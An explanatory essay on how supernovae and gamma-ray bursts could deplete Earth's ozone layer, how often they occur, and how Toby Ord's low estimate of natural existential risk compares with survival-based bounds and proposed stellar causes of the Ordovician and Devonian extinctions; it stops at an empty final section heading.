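# Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts as a natural-risk baseline against AI risk

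## How exploding stars could endanger life on Earth

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that a stellar explosion destroys humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years at about 1 in a billion. His estimate for unaligned AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals conflict with human interests, is about 1 in 10.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a permanent dystopia. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, here usually over a century. Natural risk comes from processes that humans do not cause, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars, while anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. Ord cites the low level of natural risk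 in arguing that most existential risk is now anthropogenic. Exploding stars are among the smallest natural risks, and scientists have modelled in some detail how one would affect Earth.

### Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts

A supernova is the explosion of a whole star. Some occur when a massive star runs out of fuel and its core collapses. Others occur when a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a smaller star, draws matter from a companion until it becomes unstable. A supernova radiates in all directions, so its radiation thins out with the square of the distance. If the explosion releases an energy E in gamma rays, the fluence at distance d (the total energy that arrives per unit area) is

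F = E / (4πd²)

*Ozone Depletion from Nearby Supernovae* (Gehrels, Laird and colleagues, 2003) assumes that a typical collapsing star releases about 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ joules of gamma rays. Earth would receive about 15 kilojoules per square metre from such a star 10 parsecs (about 33 light years) away, and about 150 joules per square metre from one 100 parsecs away.

A gamma-ray burst (GRB) is a flash of gamma rays that typically lasts between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. Long bursts, those over two seconds, mostly come from the collapse of certain very massive stars. Short ones probably come from mergers of neutron stars or black holes. According to *Astrophysical Ionizing Radiation and the Earth* (Melott and Thomas, 2011), a burst releases not much more energy than a supernova, but probably in two narrow beams. A planet inside a beam receives as much radiation as if the star had emitted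 a total of about 5 × 10⁴⁵ joules of gamma rays evenly in all directions, nearly 300,000 times the supernova figure above. Because the energy received per square metre falls with the square of the distance, a burst can deliver the same dose from about 500 times as far away. A typical long burst would deliver 100 kJ/m² from 2,000 parsecs away, roughly a tenth of the Galaxy's diameter.

A gamma-ray burst poses little danger outside its beam, and most beams miss Earth. Melott and Thomas estimate that 50 to 100 bursts occur for each one that astronomers can detect.

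### What the radiation does to the atmosphere

The air would absorb almost all the gamma rays before they reached the ground, mostly at a height of about 30 kilometres, in the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies. A small part of the energy would reach the ground as a flash of ultraviolet light. In *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst*, Thomas, Jackman and colleagues put the flash at about seven times the ultraviolet B of a bright sunny day. Melott and Thomas later put it at about twice the normal noon level in the tropics. The flash would last seconds and strike one side of the planet, and neither team expects it to do much harm to life as a whole.

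The lasting damage is chemical. Nitrogen molecules, which make up most of the air, have a very strong bond, and ordinary sunlight in the stratosphere leaves them alone. Gamma rays break them, and the freed atoms combine with oxygen:

N₂ → N + N

N + O₂ → NO + O

The nitric oxide (NO) then attacks ozone (O₃) in a two-step cycle:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The net effect is O₃ + O → O₂ + O₂. The cycle destroys an ozone molecule but leaves the nitric oxide unchanged, so the nitric oxide acts as a catalyst. This explains how a brief burst can destroy so much ozone. According to Gehrels and colleagues, the cycle can run several hundred times before the nitrogen oxide reacts with something else.

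Ozone normally absorbs about 90% of the Sun's ultraviolet B, a band of wavelengths that damages DNA. Thomas and colleagues estimate that losing half the ozone would let roughly three times as much reach the surface. Phytoplankton, the microscopic floating organisms at the base of the marine food chain, are the most exposed because they need sunlight and are too small to shade themselves. Increases in ultraviolet B of only 10–30% can be lethal to many of them. Deeper water gives protection, since ultraviolet B penetrates only a few metres to tens of metres.

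Nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) also reduces the sunlight reaching the ground, because it is a brown gas that absorbs visible light. Melott, Thomas and colleagues (2005), in *Climatic and biogeochemical effects of a galactic gamma ray burst*, calculated a loss of up to a few percent of sunlight at the surface, greatest at the poles, and suggested that this might be enough to start a glaciation. *Gamma-Ray Bursts as a Threat to Life on Earth* (2009) gives a smaller global average loss of about 1% for a few years. The argument for a glaciation relies on a comparison with the Little Ice Age, which a dimming of only 0.36% may have caused, but that dimming lasted for decades. Without a climate model of the burst itself, the glaciation is a conjecture. The nitrogen oxides eventually rain out as dilute nitric acid, in amounts comparable to what lightning produces, and this would partly act as fertiliser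 for land plants.

### How much ozone a burst would destroy

The most detailed figures for GRBs come from *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth* (2005), in which Thomas, Melott and colleagues simulated bursts using an atmospheric model from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The model divides the atmosphere into 18 bands of latitude and 58 levels of altitude and tracks 65 chemical species. The team ran it for about 40 simulated years until it settled, then switched to one-second time steps for a week and added a ten-second burst on the fourth day. They followed the aftermath for 20 simulated years and compared it with an identical control run without a burst. They left out modern pollutants such as CFCs because they were interested in the distant past.

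The main simulations used a gamma-ray burst with a fluence of 100 kJ/m², a conservative estimate for the strongest burst to hit Earth in the last billion years. They placed the burst over five latitudes and at four times of year. Globally averaged ozone loss peaked at 26% to 38%, and the worst loss at any one latitude was 55% to 74%. Bursts over a pole did more damage locally, and most of the damage stayed in one hemisphere because air mixes slowly across the equator. Spreading the same total energy over a thousand seconds instead of one made no significant difference.

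*The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability* (Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz, 2026) lists ozone losses of 68%, 91% and 98% for bursts of 10, 100 and 1,000 kJ/m². It cites the 2005 work for these figures, but they conflict with the original results. The table shows both sets. The two columns for total ozone refer to a burst over the equator in March.

| Fluence (kJ/m²) | Distance of a standard burst (parsecs) | Total ozone lost, global average | Total ozone lost, worst latitude | Ozone lost at 32 km altitude after one month | Loss listed by Sade and colleagues |
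|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,500 | 16% | 28% | 64% | 68% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 36% | 55% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 65% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

The figures that Sade and colleagues give probably come from a passage in which Thomas and colleagues report the ozone loss at a single height, 32 kilometres, one month after the burst. A mix-up between global averages and local peaks cannot explain the gap, because even the worst local losses in the 2005 runs are lower than those figures. *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (Piran and Jimenez, 2014) had already given 68%, 91% and 98% as average losses of the ozone layer after a month, and Sade and colleagues list the same burst probabilities as that paper. It is unclear why 64% became 68%.

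The ultraviolet light that reaches the ground depends on the total ozone overhead. A burst destroys ozone high in the atmosphere but creates some lower down, because ultraviolet light then penetrates further and splits oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms form new ozone. A worldwide loss of 68% from the weakest burst in the table would be deeper than the Antarctic ozone hole at its worst, which *Gamma-ray bursts and terrestrial planetary atmospheres* puts at about 60%. The global averages from the 2005 runs are the appropriate figures to use.

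A hundredfold increase in fluence only quadruples the average ozone loss, so depletion grows roughly as the cube root of fluence. The growth is slow because very high concentrations of nitrogen oxides partly destroy themselves and because there is only so much ozone to lose. Large errors in the assumed strength of a burst therefore cause only modest errors in the estimated damage. The researchers doubted that their model could properly handle the 1,000 kJ/m² case.

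After a burst of 100 kJ/m², global ozone loss stays at or above 10% for five to seven years, and the ozone layer returns to normal after ten to twelve. The speed of recovery depends on how quickly the nitrogen oxides sink from the stratosphere into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes them.

### What cosmic rays add after a supernova

A supernova also accelerates protons and other atomic nuclei to nearly the speed of light. These particles, called cosmic rays, break nitrogen molecules just as gamma rays do. Because they carry an electric charge, magnetic fields between the stars bend their paths, so they arrive over centuries or millennia.

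Gehrels and colleagues modelled the effects of gamma rays and cosmic rays separately for a supernova at 10 parsecs. In their model, gamma rays destroyed up to 27% of the world's ozone, but the loss shrank to a few percent within six or seven years. Cosmic rays destroyed 22%, and that loss would last as long as the cosmic rays continued to arrive. Combining the two effects, they concluded that a supernova would have to be within about 8 parsecs to double the biologically harmful ultraviolet light at Earth's surface.

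They treated cosmic rays crudely, though, by multiplying the ordinary background by 100. Thomas and Yelland (2023), in *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae*, instead calculated how the particles would diffuse through a weak, tangled magnetic field, and assumed about six times as much energy in cosmic rays. They found a global ozone loss of about 62% for a supernova at 20 parsecs, 17% at 50 parsecs and 2% at 100 parsecs. The loss peaked later for more distant supernovae, from about 100 years after the first light at 20 parsecs to 3,000 years at 100. They argue that the lethal distance should be at least 20 parsecs.

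That number is uncertain. Far more cosmic rays would arrive than Thomas and Yelland assumed if a magnetic field line ran straight from the supernova to the Solar System, and far fewer if the field ran crosswise. *Sharp Rise in Cosmic Ray Irradiation of Organisms on Earth* (2024), which examines the particles' direct effect on living things, gives a lethal distance of 18 parsecs with one published cosmic-ray spectrum and only 3 to 8 parsecs with the others. It also cites an estimate of 20 to 50 parsecs for supernovae that are unusually bright in X-rays. Together, these estimates suggest an outer limit of tens of parsecs.

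### From a geological rate to a chance per century

Astronomers usually express the danger as a number of events per billion years, whereas Ord's figures are probabilities per century. If events occur at random at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT), which is almost exactly λT when λT is tiny. For one event per 500 million years, the chance per century is therefore 100/500,000,000, or 1 in 5 million.

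Melott and Thomas estimate that 2 × (D/100)³ supernovae occur within D parsecs of Earth per million years. Within 10 parsecs, their lethal distance, that is 2 per billion years, or the same 1 in 5 million per century calculated above. They estimate about 4 dangerous GRBs of both kinds combined per billion years, or 1 in 2.5 million per century.

The estimated risk depends heavily on the lethal distance because the supernova formula cubes it. At 20 parsecs, it gives eight times as many events as at 10 parsecs, and the chance per century rises to 1 in 625,000. But newer star counts suggest a lower rate. In *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc*, Quintana, Wright and Martínez García (2025) surveyed the hot, massive stars near the Sun and inferred only 2.0 to 2.5 core-collapse supernovae per billion years within 20 parsecs, or between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 4 million per century. Their figure leaves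 out exploding white dwarfs, perhaps a third of all supernovae. Even with those included, the lower rate roughly offsets the larger lethal distance.

For GRBs, Piran and Jimenez find a 50% chance that at least one long burst of 100 kJ/m² struck Earth in the last 500 million years. At a steady rate, that is one event per 720 million years, or about 1 in 7 million per century. For a burst of 1,000 kJ/m², they find a 4% chance over the same period, or about 1 in 120 million per century. Their total rate is within a factor of three of Melott and Thomas's, but the agreement is partly luck, because Melott and Thomas attribute most of the danger to short bursts, while Piran and Jimenez find short bursts negligible. Nobody has observed a GRB in the Milky Way, so both teams extrapolate from other galaxies. Both also cut the rate of long bursts to about a tenth because these seem to occur mostly in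 galaxies with fewer heavy elements than ours. All these rates are averages over geological time, and the rate of nearby supernovae rises whenever the Sun passes near a region where stars are forming.

The probabilities are for a given level of damage to the ozone layer, not for mass extinction or human extinction. Melott and Thomas call an event "extinction level" if it removes about 30% of the world's ozone, because this would nearly double the ultraviolet B at the surface and could be expected to bring down the marine food chain. They say this threshold is not precise. A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of the world's species in a geologically short time, and it is disputed whether a stellar explosion has ever caused one, for example at the end of the Ordovician period some 445 million years ago. Humans could survive an event that killed most plankton, since they can go indoors,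 store food and cover their skin. Converting 1 in 5 million into a probability of human extinction would require multiplying it by the chance that such an event leaves no survivors, and the atmospheric models contain no estimate of that chance.

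## Ord's case that natural extinction risk is small

In *The Precipice*, Ord first estimates the risk in an average century. He puts the chance of a supernova that destroys at least 30% of the ozone layer at about 1 in 5 million, and the chance of a gamma-ray burst that does so at about 1 in 2.5 million. These figures match the rates in the paper by Melott and Thomas. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the same paper for one dangerous stellar explosion every 250 to 500 million years. However, 250 million years is the interval for gamma-ray bursts alone and 500 million is the interval for supernovae alone, so the two together would occur about once every 170 million years.

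### From 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in a billion

Adding the two rates gives

1/5,000,000 + 1/2,500,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁷ per century

or about 1 in 1.7 million. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from stellar explosions over the next hundred years is about 600 times smaller. The difference has two sources: astronomers see no nearby star that looks ready to explode, and humanity would probably survive the loss of much of the ozone layer.

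The lack of candidates is most reassuring for the supernovae of massive stars, because these stars are bright and hard to overlook. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord said that a dangerous supernova would have to be within about 30 light years, and that no star in that range appears to be near the end of its life. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Violent supernovae 'triggered at least two Earth extinctions'*, the only nearby stars that could explode within the next million years or so are Antares and Betelgeuse. Both are more than 500 light years (150 parsecs) away, well beyond any lethal distance researchers have proposed.

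Gamma-ray bursts are harder to rule out because they can do harm from farther away, and Melott and Thomas caution that short ones may arrive with little or no warning. Ord therefore treats the lack of visible candidates as only a moderate reason to lower the figure for bursts. Even if the supernova risk were zero, the burst rate of 1 in 2.5 million would be 400 times his final estimate, so most of the reduction must come from his view that people would survive.

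Ord's reasons for that view are informal. He told the interviewers that extra ultraviolet light is not a very plausible way to kill everyone, since farmers could wear protective suits, and automated tractors already do much of the work in some countries. The factor of 600 is a judgement. Ord presents all his estimates as orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, and this one could be much further off. But the possible error is limited, because the risk cannot exceed the rate of the explosions. If his risk estimate were a hundred times too low, the risk would be 1 in 10 million per century.

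### The other natural risks

Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million over the next century, and from supervolcanic eruptions at about 1 in 10,000. His total for all natural risks is also about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes. The risk from stellar explosions could be a thousand times higher than he estimates without noticeably changing that total.

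The asteroid figure is low partly because astronomers have searched for large asteroids. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they have tracked 95% of those more than a kilometre across, and that the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. Many such impacts would leave survivors. Volcanologists have no comparable catalogue of future eruptions. Ord points out that nobody has ever observed the build-up to a supervolcanic eruption, so nobody knows how to read the warning signs.

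Even the past frequency of these eruptions is uncertain. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists published estimates of one eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years. At the higher frequency, the chance of an eruption is about 1 in 170 per century. Ord's estimate would then imply that roughly one in 60 eruptions would be an existential catastrophe, whereas at the lower frequency it would imply that nearly all of them would be. The natural baseline, or total natural risk per century, therefore depends heavily on one poorly known hazard.

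### The argument from survival

A list of hazards can also be incomplete. Scientists recognised several of the hazards on Ord's list only in the last hundred years, and they may find more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how long humans have survived all natural hazards, known and unknown.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 540 million. The true risk is therefore almost certainly lower than 1%.

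To turn this into a bound, the researchers assume a constant extinction rate μ per year. If T is the lifespan of the species, the probability of surviving for at least t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

With t fixed at the length of the human record, this expression gives the likelihood of each possible rate μ, which is how probable the record would be if that rate were correct. The probability that the rate is correct also depends on prior beliefs. The researchers compare each rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million per year, at which survival to the present would be almost certain.

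With the modest cutoff, the upper bound on extinction risk is 1 in 87,000 per year, a rate that would make humanity's 200,000-year survival record about a tenth as likely as a very low rate would. With the strict cutoff, the bound is about 1 in 14,000 per year, which would make the record a millionth as likely. Longer records give tighter bounds if earlier humans faced a similar risk. The last column below multiplies the annual bound from the modest cutoff by 100.

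| Start of the record | Length (years) | Strict bound, per year | Modest bound, per year | Modest bound, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Early modern fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

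*The Precipice* applies the same reasoning with different cutoffs. Ord is extremely confident that natural risk is below 0.34% per century, a rate at which humans would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving this long. His best guess from the record is at most 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is the average rate if one starts by treating all rates as equally plausible and then updates on 2,000 centuries of survival. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) instead estimates the annual probability of an event that has not happened in n years as 1/(3n), which gives about 1 in 6,000 per century.

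None of these figures is as low as 1 in 10,000, though the one from the two-million-year record of *Homo* comes close. Ord's total therefore needs further support from studies of individual hazards and the fossil record. There have been five major mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or roughly 1 per million centuries. If only events on that scale could eliminate a species spread across the whole planet, the natural risk would be far below 1 in 10,000.

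### Whether survivors can trust their own record

One objection to treating humanity's long survival as evidence of low natural risk is that nobody could have observed a history in which humans died out. This bias is called an observation selection effect. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that if intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to appear, its members will always find that their planet has survived that long, even if catastrophes sterilise a typical region of space every thousand years. To avoid this bias, they looked at when habitable planets form. If sterilising events were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than Earth did. Their method gives an upper limit of about one event per billion years, but it covers only events that destroy planets or all life on them.

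For human extinction, Ord replied to the interviewers that people might have asked the same question much earlier in the species' history, so the length of the record is still informative. Koehler objected that a younger species would not have been clever enough to ask. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had examined this possibility by adding a second random quantity, the time S that humans need to reach "observerhood", the ability to gather and analyse data about their own past. They then recalculated the likelihood on the condition that humans survive at least until S. They tried four models of how observerhood arises:

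- a single chance event, such as a mutation that made language possible, with the same probability every year
- a single event that becomes more probable over time, for instance as populations grow
- several chance steps in sequence, such as advances in tools, culture and language
- a fixed waiting time, with no element of chance

In the model where observers have a constant yearly chance of arising, the correction is small even if that chance is extremely low. As the chance approaches zero, the likelihood becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The factor 1 + μt grows only linearly with μ, while the exponential shrinks much faster. The modest bound weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 per year, and the strict one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

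The reason is that when extinction risk is high, observers tend to appear early if they appear at all. Suppose that humans typically die out within 1,000 years but need a million years on average to become observers. A few lineages would still become observers by luck, most of them within about 1,000 years, because few would survive longer. Their scientists would find a history much shorter than 200,000 years. The models in which the chance of becoming observers rises over time, or in which the process takes several steps, give similar results unless their settings make early observers almost impossible.

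With a fixed waiting time, no observers can appear early by luck. If observers always take τ years to appear, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)), and only the years after τ count as evidence. With a wait of 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of the record count, and they are too few to exclude even an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a model implausible. At that extinction rate, humans would have only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper says 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts that much luck in survival should also allow for some luck in the timing of science. They add that modern behaviour, such as symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago but appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. Cultural development therefore did not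 follow one schedule, though making art is very different from the science of dating fossils. Climate may also have constrained when science could develop. Baum notes that the warm period of the last 10,000 years may have been crucial for civilisation, and that *Homo sapiens* had lived through only one earlier such period.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the correction is unnecessary. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could discover because they would have left no one alive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2010, argued that the shadow leads people to underestimate risks. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. In histories with survivors, eruptions occur in only about one period in 11, so the observed frequency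 is 5.5 times too low.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but says it omits half the evidence. If eruptions were that frequent and that deadly, humans would have a 55% chance of surviving each period and about a 1 in 160,000 chance of surviving twenty. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are less frequent. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so with a long enough record the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

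The same point applies to the observerhood models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated survival until observerhood as given and asked only what the rest of the record adds. Yet that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Taking all of it into account, Thomas obtains the likelihood

P(S ≤ t) × e^(−μt)

where P(S ≤ t) is the chance that humans who survive for t years have become observers by then. This chance does not depend on μ, so it drops out when one extinction rate is compared with another. The original bounds return unchanged, even with a fixed waiting time.

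Thomas illustrates the argument with a Martian whose existence never depended on events on Earth. She could clearly treat humanity's long history as evidence that human extinction is improbable. A human who knows the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise just because he is one of the survivors.

The dispute is not fully settled. Thomas assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist, and he acknowledges that this is controversial. Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) takes the opposing view that survival bias may hide natural dangers and cut Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred. That would still leave at least millions of years, or a risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord told the interviewers that some theories of observer selection, if true, would challenge parts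 of his book. But the survival bound would fail badly only if Thomas's reasoning were wrong and science could hardly have arisen any sooner than it did.

### Other species and changing risks

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked their bound against evidence that depends less on human survival. Estimates for mammals range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the highest equals a risk of about 1 in 5,600 per century. Among hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant rate, those lifespans imply a risk between 1 in 8,900 and 1 in 14,000 per century, on either side of Ord's total. These rates probably overstate the danger from sudden catastrophes, because competitors displaced some of these species and our own lineage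 probably drove some hominins extinct. Mass extinctions are much rarer, occurring about once every 30 million years even when 13 lesser ones are added to the major five.

Most super-eruptions would not cause extinction, so the bound can hold even if they occur once every 17,000 years, which is more often than the modest limit on extinction. No other hazard seems to conflict with the bound. The largest eruption of the past two million years occurred at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no population crash at that time. If humans had survived only by extraordinary luck, other species should show more damage.

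The survival bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Ord thinks most natural risks have fallen, because people now live on many continents, grow many crops and have better technology. Humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years. Baum replies that modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans did not have. A solar storm could disable electrical grids today but would not have harmed a band of foragers. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, so the long record of human survival is weak evidence of whether civilisation could withstand or recover from a global disaster.

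This objection affects Ord's total because existential catastrophe includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Most of the risk he assigns to supervolcanoes, and so most of his natural baseline, comes from possible collapse, about which the survival record offers little direct evidence. Baum makes an exception for stellar explosions, the only natural hazard he surveys in which human activity plays no apparent part. But he assumes the explosions would kill most or all living things, whereas after the ozone losses in the atmospheric models, much would depend on whether people could keep producing food.

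Disease is the clearest case of a natural hazard that people may have made worse. Travel and trade can now carry an infection around the world, although medicine has also improved. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for the extinction risk from natural disease to exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, modern conditions must have multiplied it at least 14 times, and up to 870 times under their tightest bound. Because modern conditions may have raised the risk, Ord leaves naturally arising pandemics out of his natural total and estimates their risk separately at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Including them would double the baseline.

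## Whether a stellar explosion has caused a mass extinction

Mass extinctions are rare, which is one reason to think natural extinction risk is low. Astronomers have proposed that a stellar explosion caused each of two of the five major mass extinctions, the Late Ordovician and the Late Devonian. The causes of these two are less settled than those of the other three, which ÓhÉigeartaigh links to flood basalts, vast lava eruptions that last hundreds of thousands of years. The latest of those three also coincided with an asteroid impact, the leading explanation for the death of the dinosaurs.

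### A gamma-ray burst in the Ordovician

The Late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago, killed about 85% of marine species in two pulses, half a million to two million years apart. Melott, Lieberman and colleagues (2004), in *Did a gamma-ray burst initiate the late Ordovician mass extinction?*, proposed that a gamma-ray burst started it. In their account, the burst thinned the ozone layer, ultraviolet light killed organisms near the sea surface, and nitrogen dioxide then blocked enough sunlight to help bring on an ice age. They called this a "credible working hypothesis".

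Part of their case is that a dangerous burst has probably hit Earth at some time. They treated a typical burst within 3,000 parsecs as dangerous. From the rate of bursts in the nearby universe and the number of galaxies there, they estimated that a galaxy like ours produces a burst pointed at Earth about once every 7 million years. The area within 3,000 parsecs of Earth is about a twenty-fifth of the Galaxy's disc, so a dangerous burst would occur about every 170 million years. They called this method crude. Their more conservative estimate, based on the blue light of the short-lived stars that probably produce bursts, was one every 500 million years.

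They also cited the pattern of extinctions. Species in shallow water suffered more than those in deep water, and floating organisms died out before those on the seabed. Burrowing bivalves survived better than those living on the surface of the sediment. Among trilobites, a group of extinct marine arthropods, those with floating larvae were 1.5 times as likely to disappear as those with seabed larvae, and the risk rose with the length of the floating stage. Water and sediment block ultraviolet light, so damage to the ozone layer would produce this pattern.

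The third part of the case is the sudden ice age. The climate had been warm, and the climate models available in 2004 produced a glaciation only with an external trigger. A burst could have provided one by reducing sunlight, though this remains a conjecture.

Glaciation could also explain why more species died in shallow water, because growing ice sheets lower the sea level and destroy shallow habitats. It explains the timing less well, since graptolites, which were floating colonial animals, suffered their main losses before the climate cooled and the sea level fell. A burst would fit that order, but so would any other disturbance that came before the ice. The larval evidence is harder to dismiss. In the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, well-studied marine groups with floating larvae did not fare statistically significantly worse than others, so the Ordovician pattern does not occur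 in every mass extinction. Data on the other three major mass extinctions were too sparse for a comparison.

Melott and Thomas (2008), in *Late Ordovician geographic patterns of extinction compared with simulations*, tried a more direct test. They simulated bursts over seven latitudes from the equator to the South Pole, calculated the DNA damage from the extra ultraviolet light at each latitude, and compared the results with extinction rates on three ancient continents. Most of the simulated bursts did the greatest damage in the tropics, but the fossils show the lowest losses on the continent nearest the equator. Only a burst within 15 degrees of the South Pole matched the fossil pattern.

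The match only weakly supports the hypothesis. There were only three data points, the researchers could shift each simulated curve up or down to fit them, and the fossil data cover a longer period than the first pulse of extinction. A burst so close to the pole is also unlikely. If bursts are equally likely to come from any direction, only about 1.7% come from within 15 degrees of the South Pole, and the 2004 paper had called a purely polar burst "highly improbable". Melott and Thomas say that their result does not prove the hypothesis. It does predict that land north of the equator at the time, including parts of today's northern China and New Guinea, should have escaped most of the first pulse.

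### Geological explanations for the Ordovician

The usual explanation is glaciation. Rapid cooling and a falling sea level would account for the first pulse, and rapid warming afterwards for the second. Melott and colleagues do not dispute that cooling contributed, and their hypothesis is partly about what caused it. They mention that the cooling could have happened without a burst if more organic carbon was buried in sediments, which would have removed carbon dioxide from the air.

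The geologists David Bond and Stephen Grasby argued in 2020 that volcanism, warming and a loss of oxygen in the sea caused the Ordovician extinction, rather than cooling and glaciation. Their evidence comes from the chemistry of rocks at Dob's Linn in Scotland, including mercury, which volcanoes emit. If they are right, the extinction resembles the three that coincided with flood basalts, and whatever caused the ice age would no longer account for the deaths. Volcanism could also have harmed marine life before the main cooling, which would remove one advantage of the gamma-ray burst hypothesis.

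Geologists still disagree about how much ice, eruptions and oxygen-poor water each contributed to the extinction. All three leave traces in rock, but nobody has found a physical trace of a burst. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) describes the extinction as particularly compatible with a burst but its cause as unproven.

### A supernova in the Devonian

Few new species appeared during the Late Devonian, and the long decline included two pulses of extinction: the Kellwasser event, about 372 million years ago, and the more moderate Hangenberg event, about 359 million years ago. Rocks from around the time of the second event contain plant spores with malformed spines and dark walls, possible signs of damage by ultraviolet B. Marshall and colleagues, who studied the spores, suggested that a warming climate had produced stronger storms, which carried water vapour into the stratosphere,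 where it set off reactions that destroy ozone.

Fields, Melott and colleagues (2020), in *Supernova Triggers for End-Devonian Extinctions*, doubted that storms could do enough damage. Water vapour from storms would reach only 12 to 18 kilometres, below most of the ozone. Each storm would affect an area about 100 kilometres across for a week at most, while malformed spores appear in the rocks over many thousands of years. They proposed instead that one or more supernovae exploded about 20 parsecs away. Cosmic rays from a supernova could reach Earth for up to 100,000 years and thin the ozone layer worldwide for thousands of years.

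A supernova explains the duration better than storms do, but not the whole sequence. Spores and pollen lost diversity about 300,000 years before the main pulse of extinctions, and the cosmic rays from a single supernova would not last that long. Several supernovae could span the gap, and Fields and colleagues think several are likely because massive stars usually form in clusters. They suggest that others could also explain the Kellwasser event. But if explosions can be added to fit the record, the hypothesis is difficult to test by timing alone. Other researchers attribute the Devonian ozone loss to volcanic eruptions.

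Fields and colleagues also suggested that muons, penetrating particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere, might have harmed large animals deep in the sea. Thomas and Yelland later modelled the effect and found that muons are unlikely to be a significant threat from supernovae more than 20 parsecs away, so the proposed supernova is at the edge of the range where muons could do significant harm.

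The Devonian paper weakens the case for a burst in the Ordovician, even though three of its authors, Melott, Lieberman and Thomas, also co-wrote the 2004 proposal. It discounts gamma-ray bursts because the ozone layer recovers within about ten years of one, which would probably prevent lasting damage to life. It also cites research in which short exposure to much stronger ultraviolet B, equivalent to losing about half the ozone overhead, did not greatly reduce marine phytoplankton productivity. The 2004 proposal had relied on evidence that much smaller increases can kill many such organisms.

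### Why a plausible rate is not evidence

Fields and colleagues estimated that about four massive stars explode within 20 parsecs of Earth per billion years. The star census by Quintana and colleagues lowered this to about 2.5, and they concluded that the rate was consistent with a nearby supernova having caused the Late Devonian extinction, the Late Ordovician one or both. (They cite the Devonian paper but date the extinction to 372 million years ago, the time of the Kellwasser event, whereas the evidence from spores concerns the Hangenberg event.)

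A rate of 2.5 per billion years implies an average of 1.25 such supernovae in the last 500 million years, and about a 71% chance of at least one. A nearby supernova is therefore likely to have occurred in that time, but the rate does not indicate when, and the chance for any particular million years is only about 1 in 400. The number of massive stars near the Sun today would also be the same if ice and volcanoes had caused every extinction in the fossil record. Flood basalts occur every 20 to 30 million years, often enough to account for all five major extinctions several times over, but geologists still look for eruptions of the right age before blaming them for an extinction.

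Fields and colleagues put the "kill distance" for a full mass extinction at about 10 parsecs. A sphere of that radius has an eighth of the volume of a 20-parsec sphere, so the same census implies only about 0.3 supernovae per billion years inside it, and a chance of about 14% that one occurred in the last 500 million years. If every supernova within 20 parsecs caused a mass extinction, the fossil record should contain about one extinction of this kind, and the two mass extinctions without a settled cause would be the natural candidates.

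### How lethal the explosions would be

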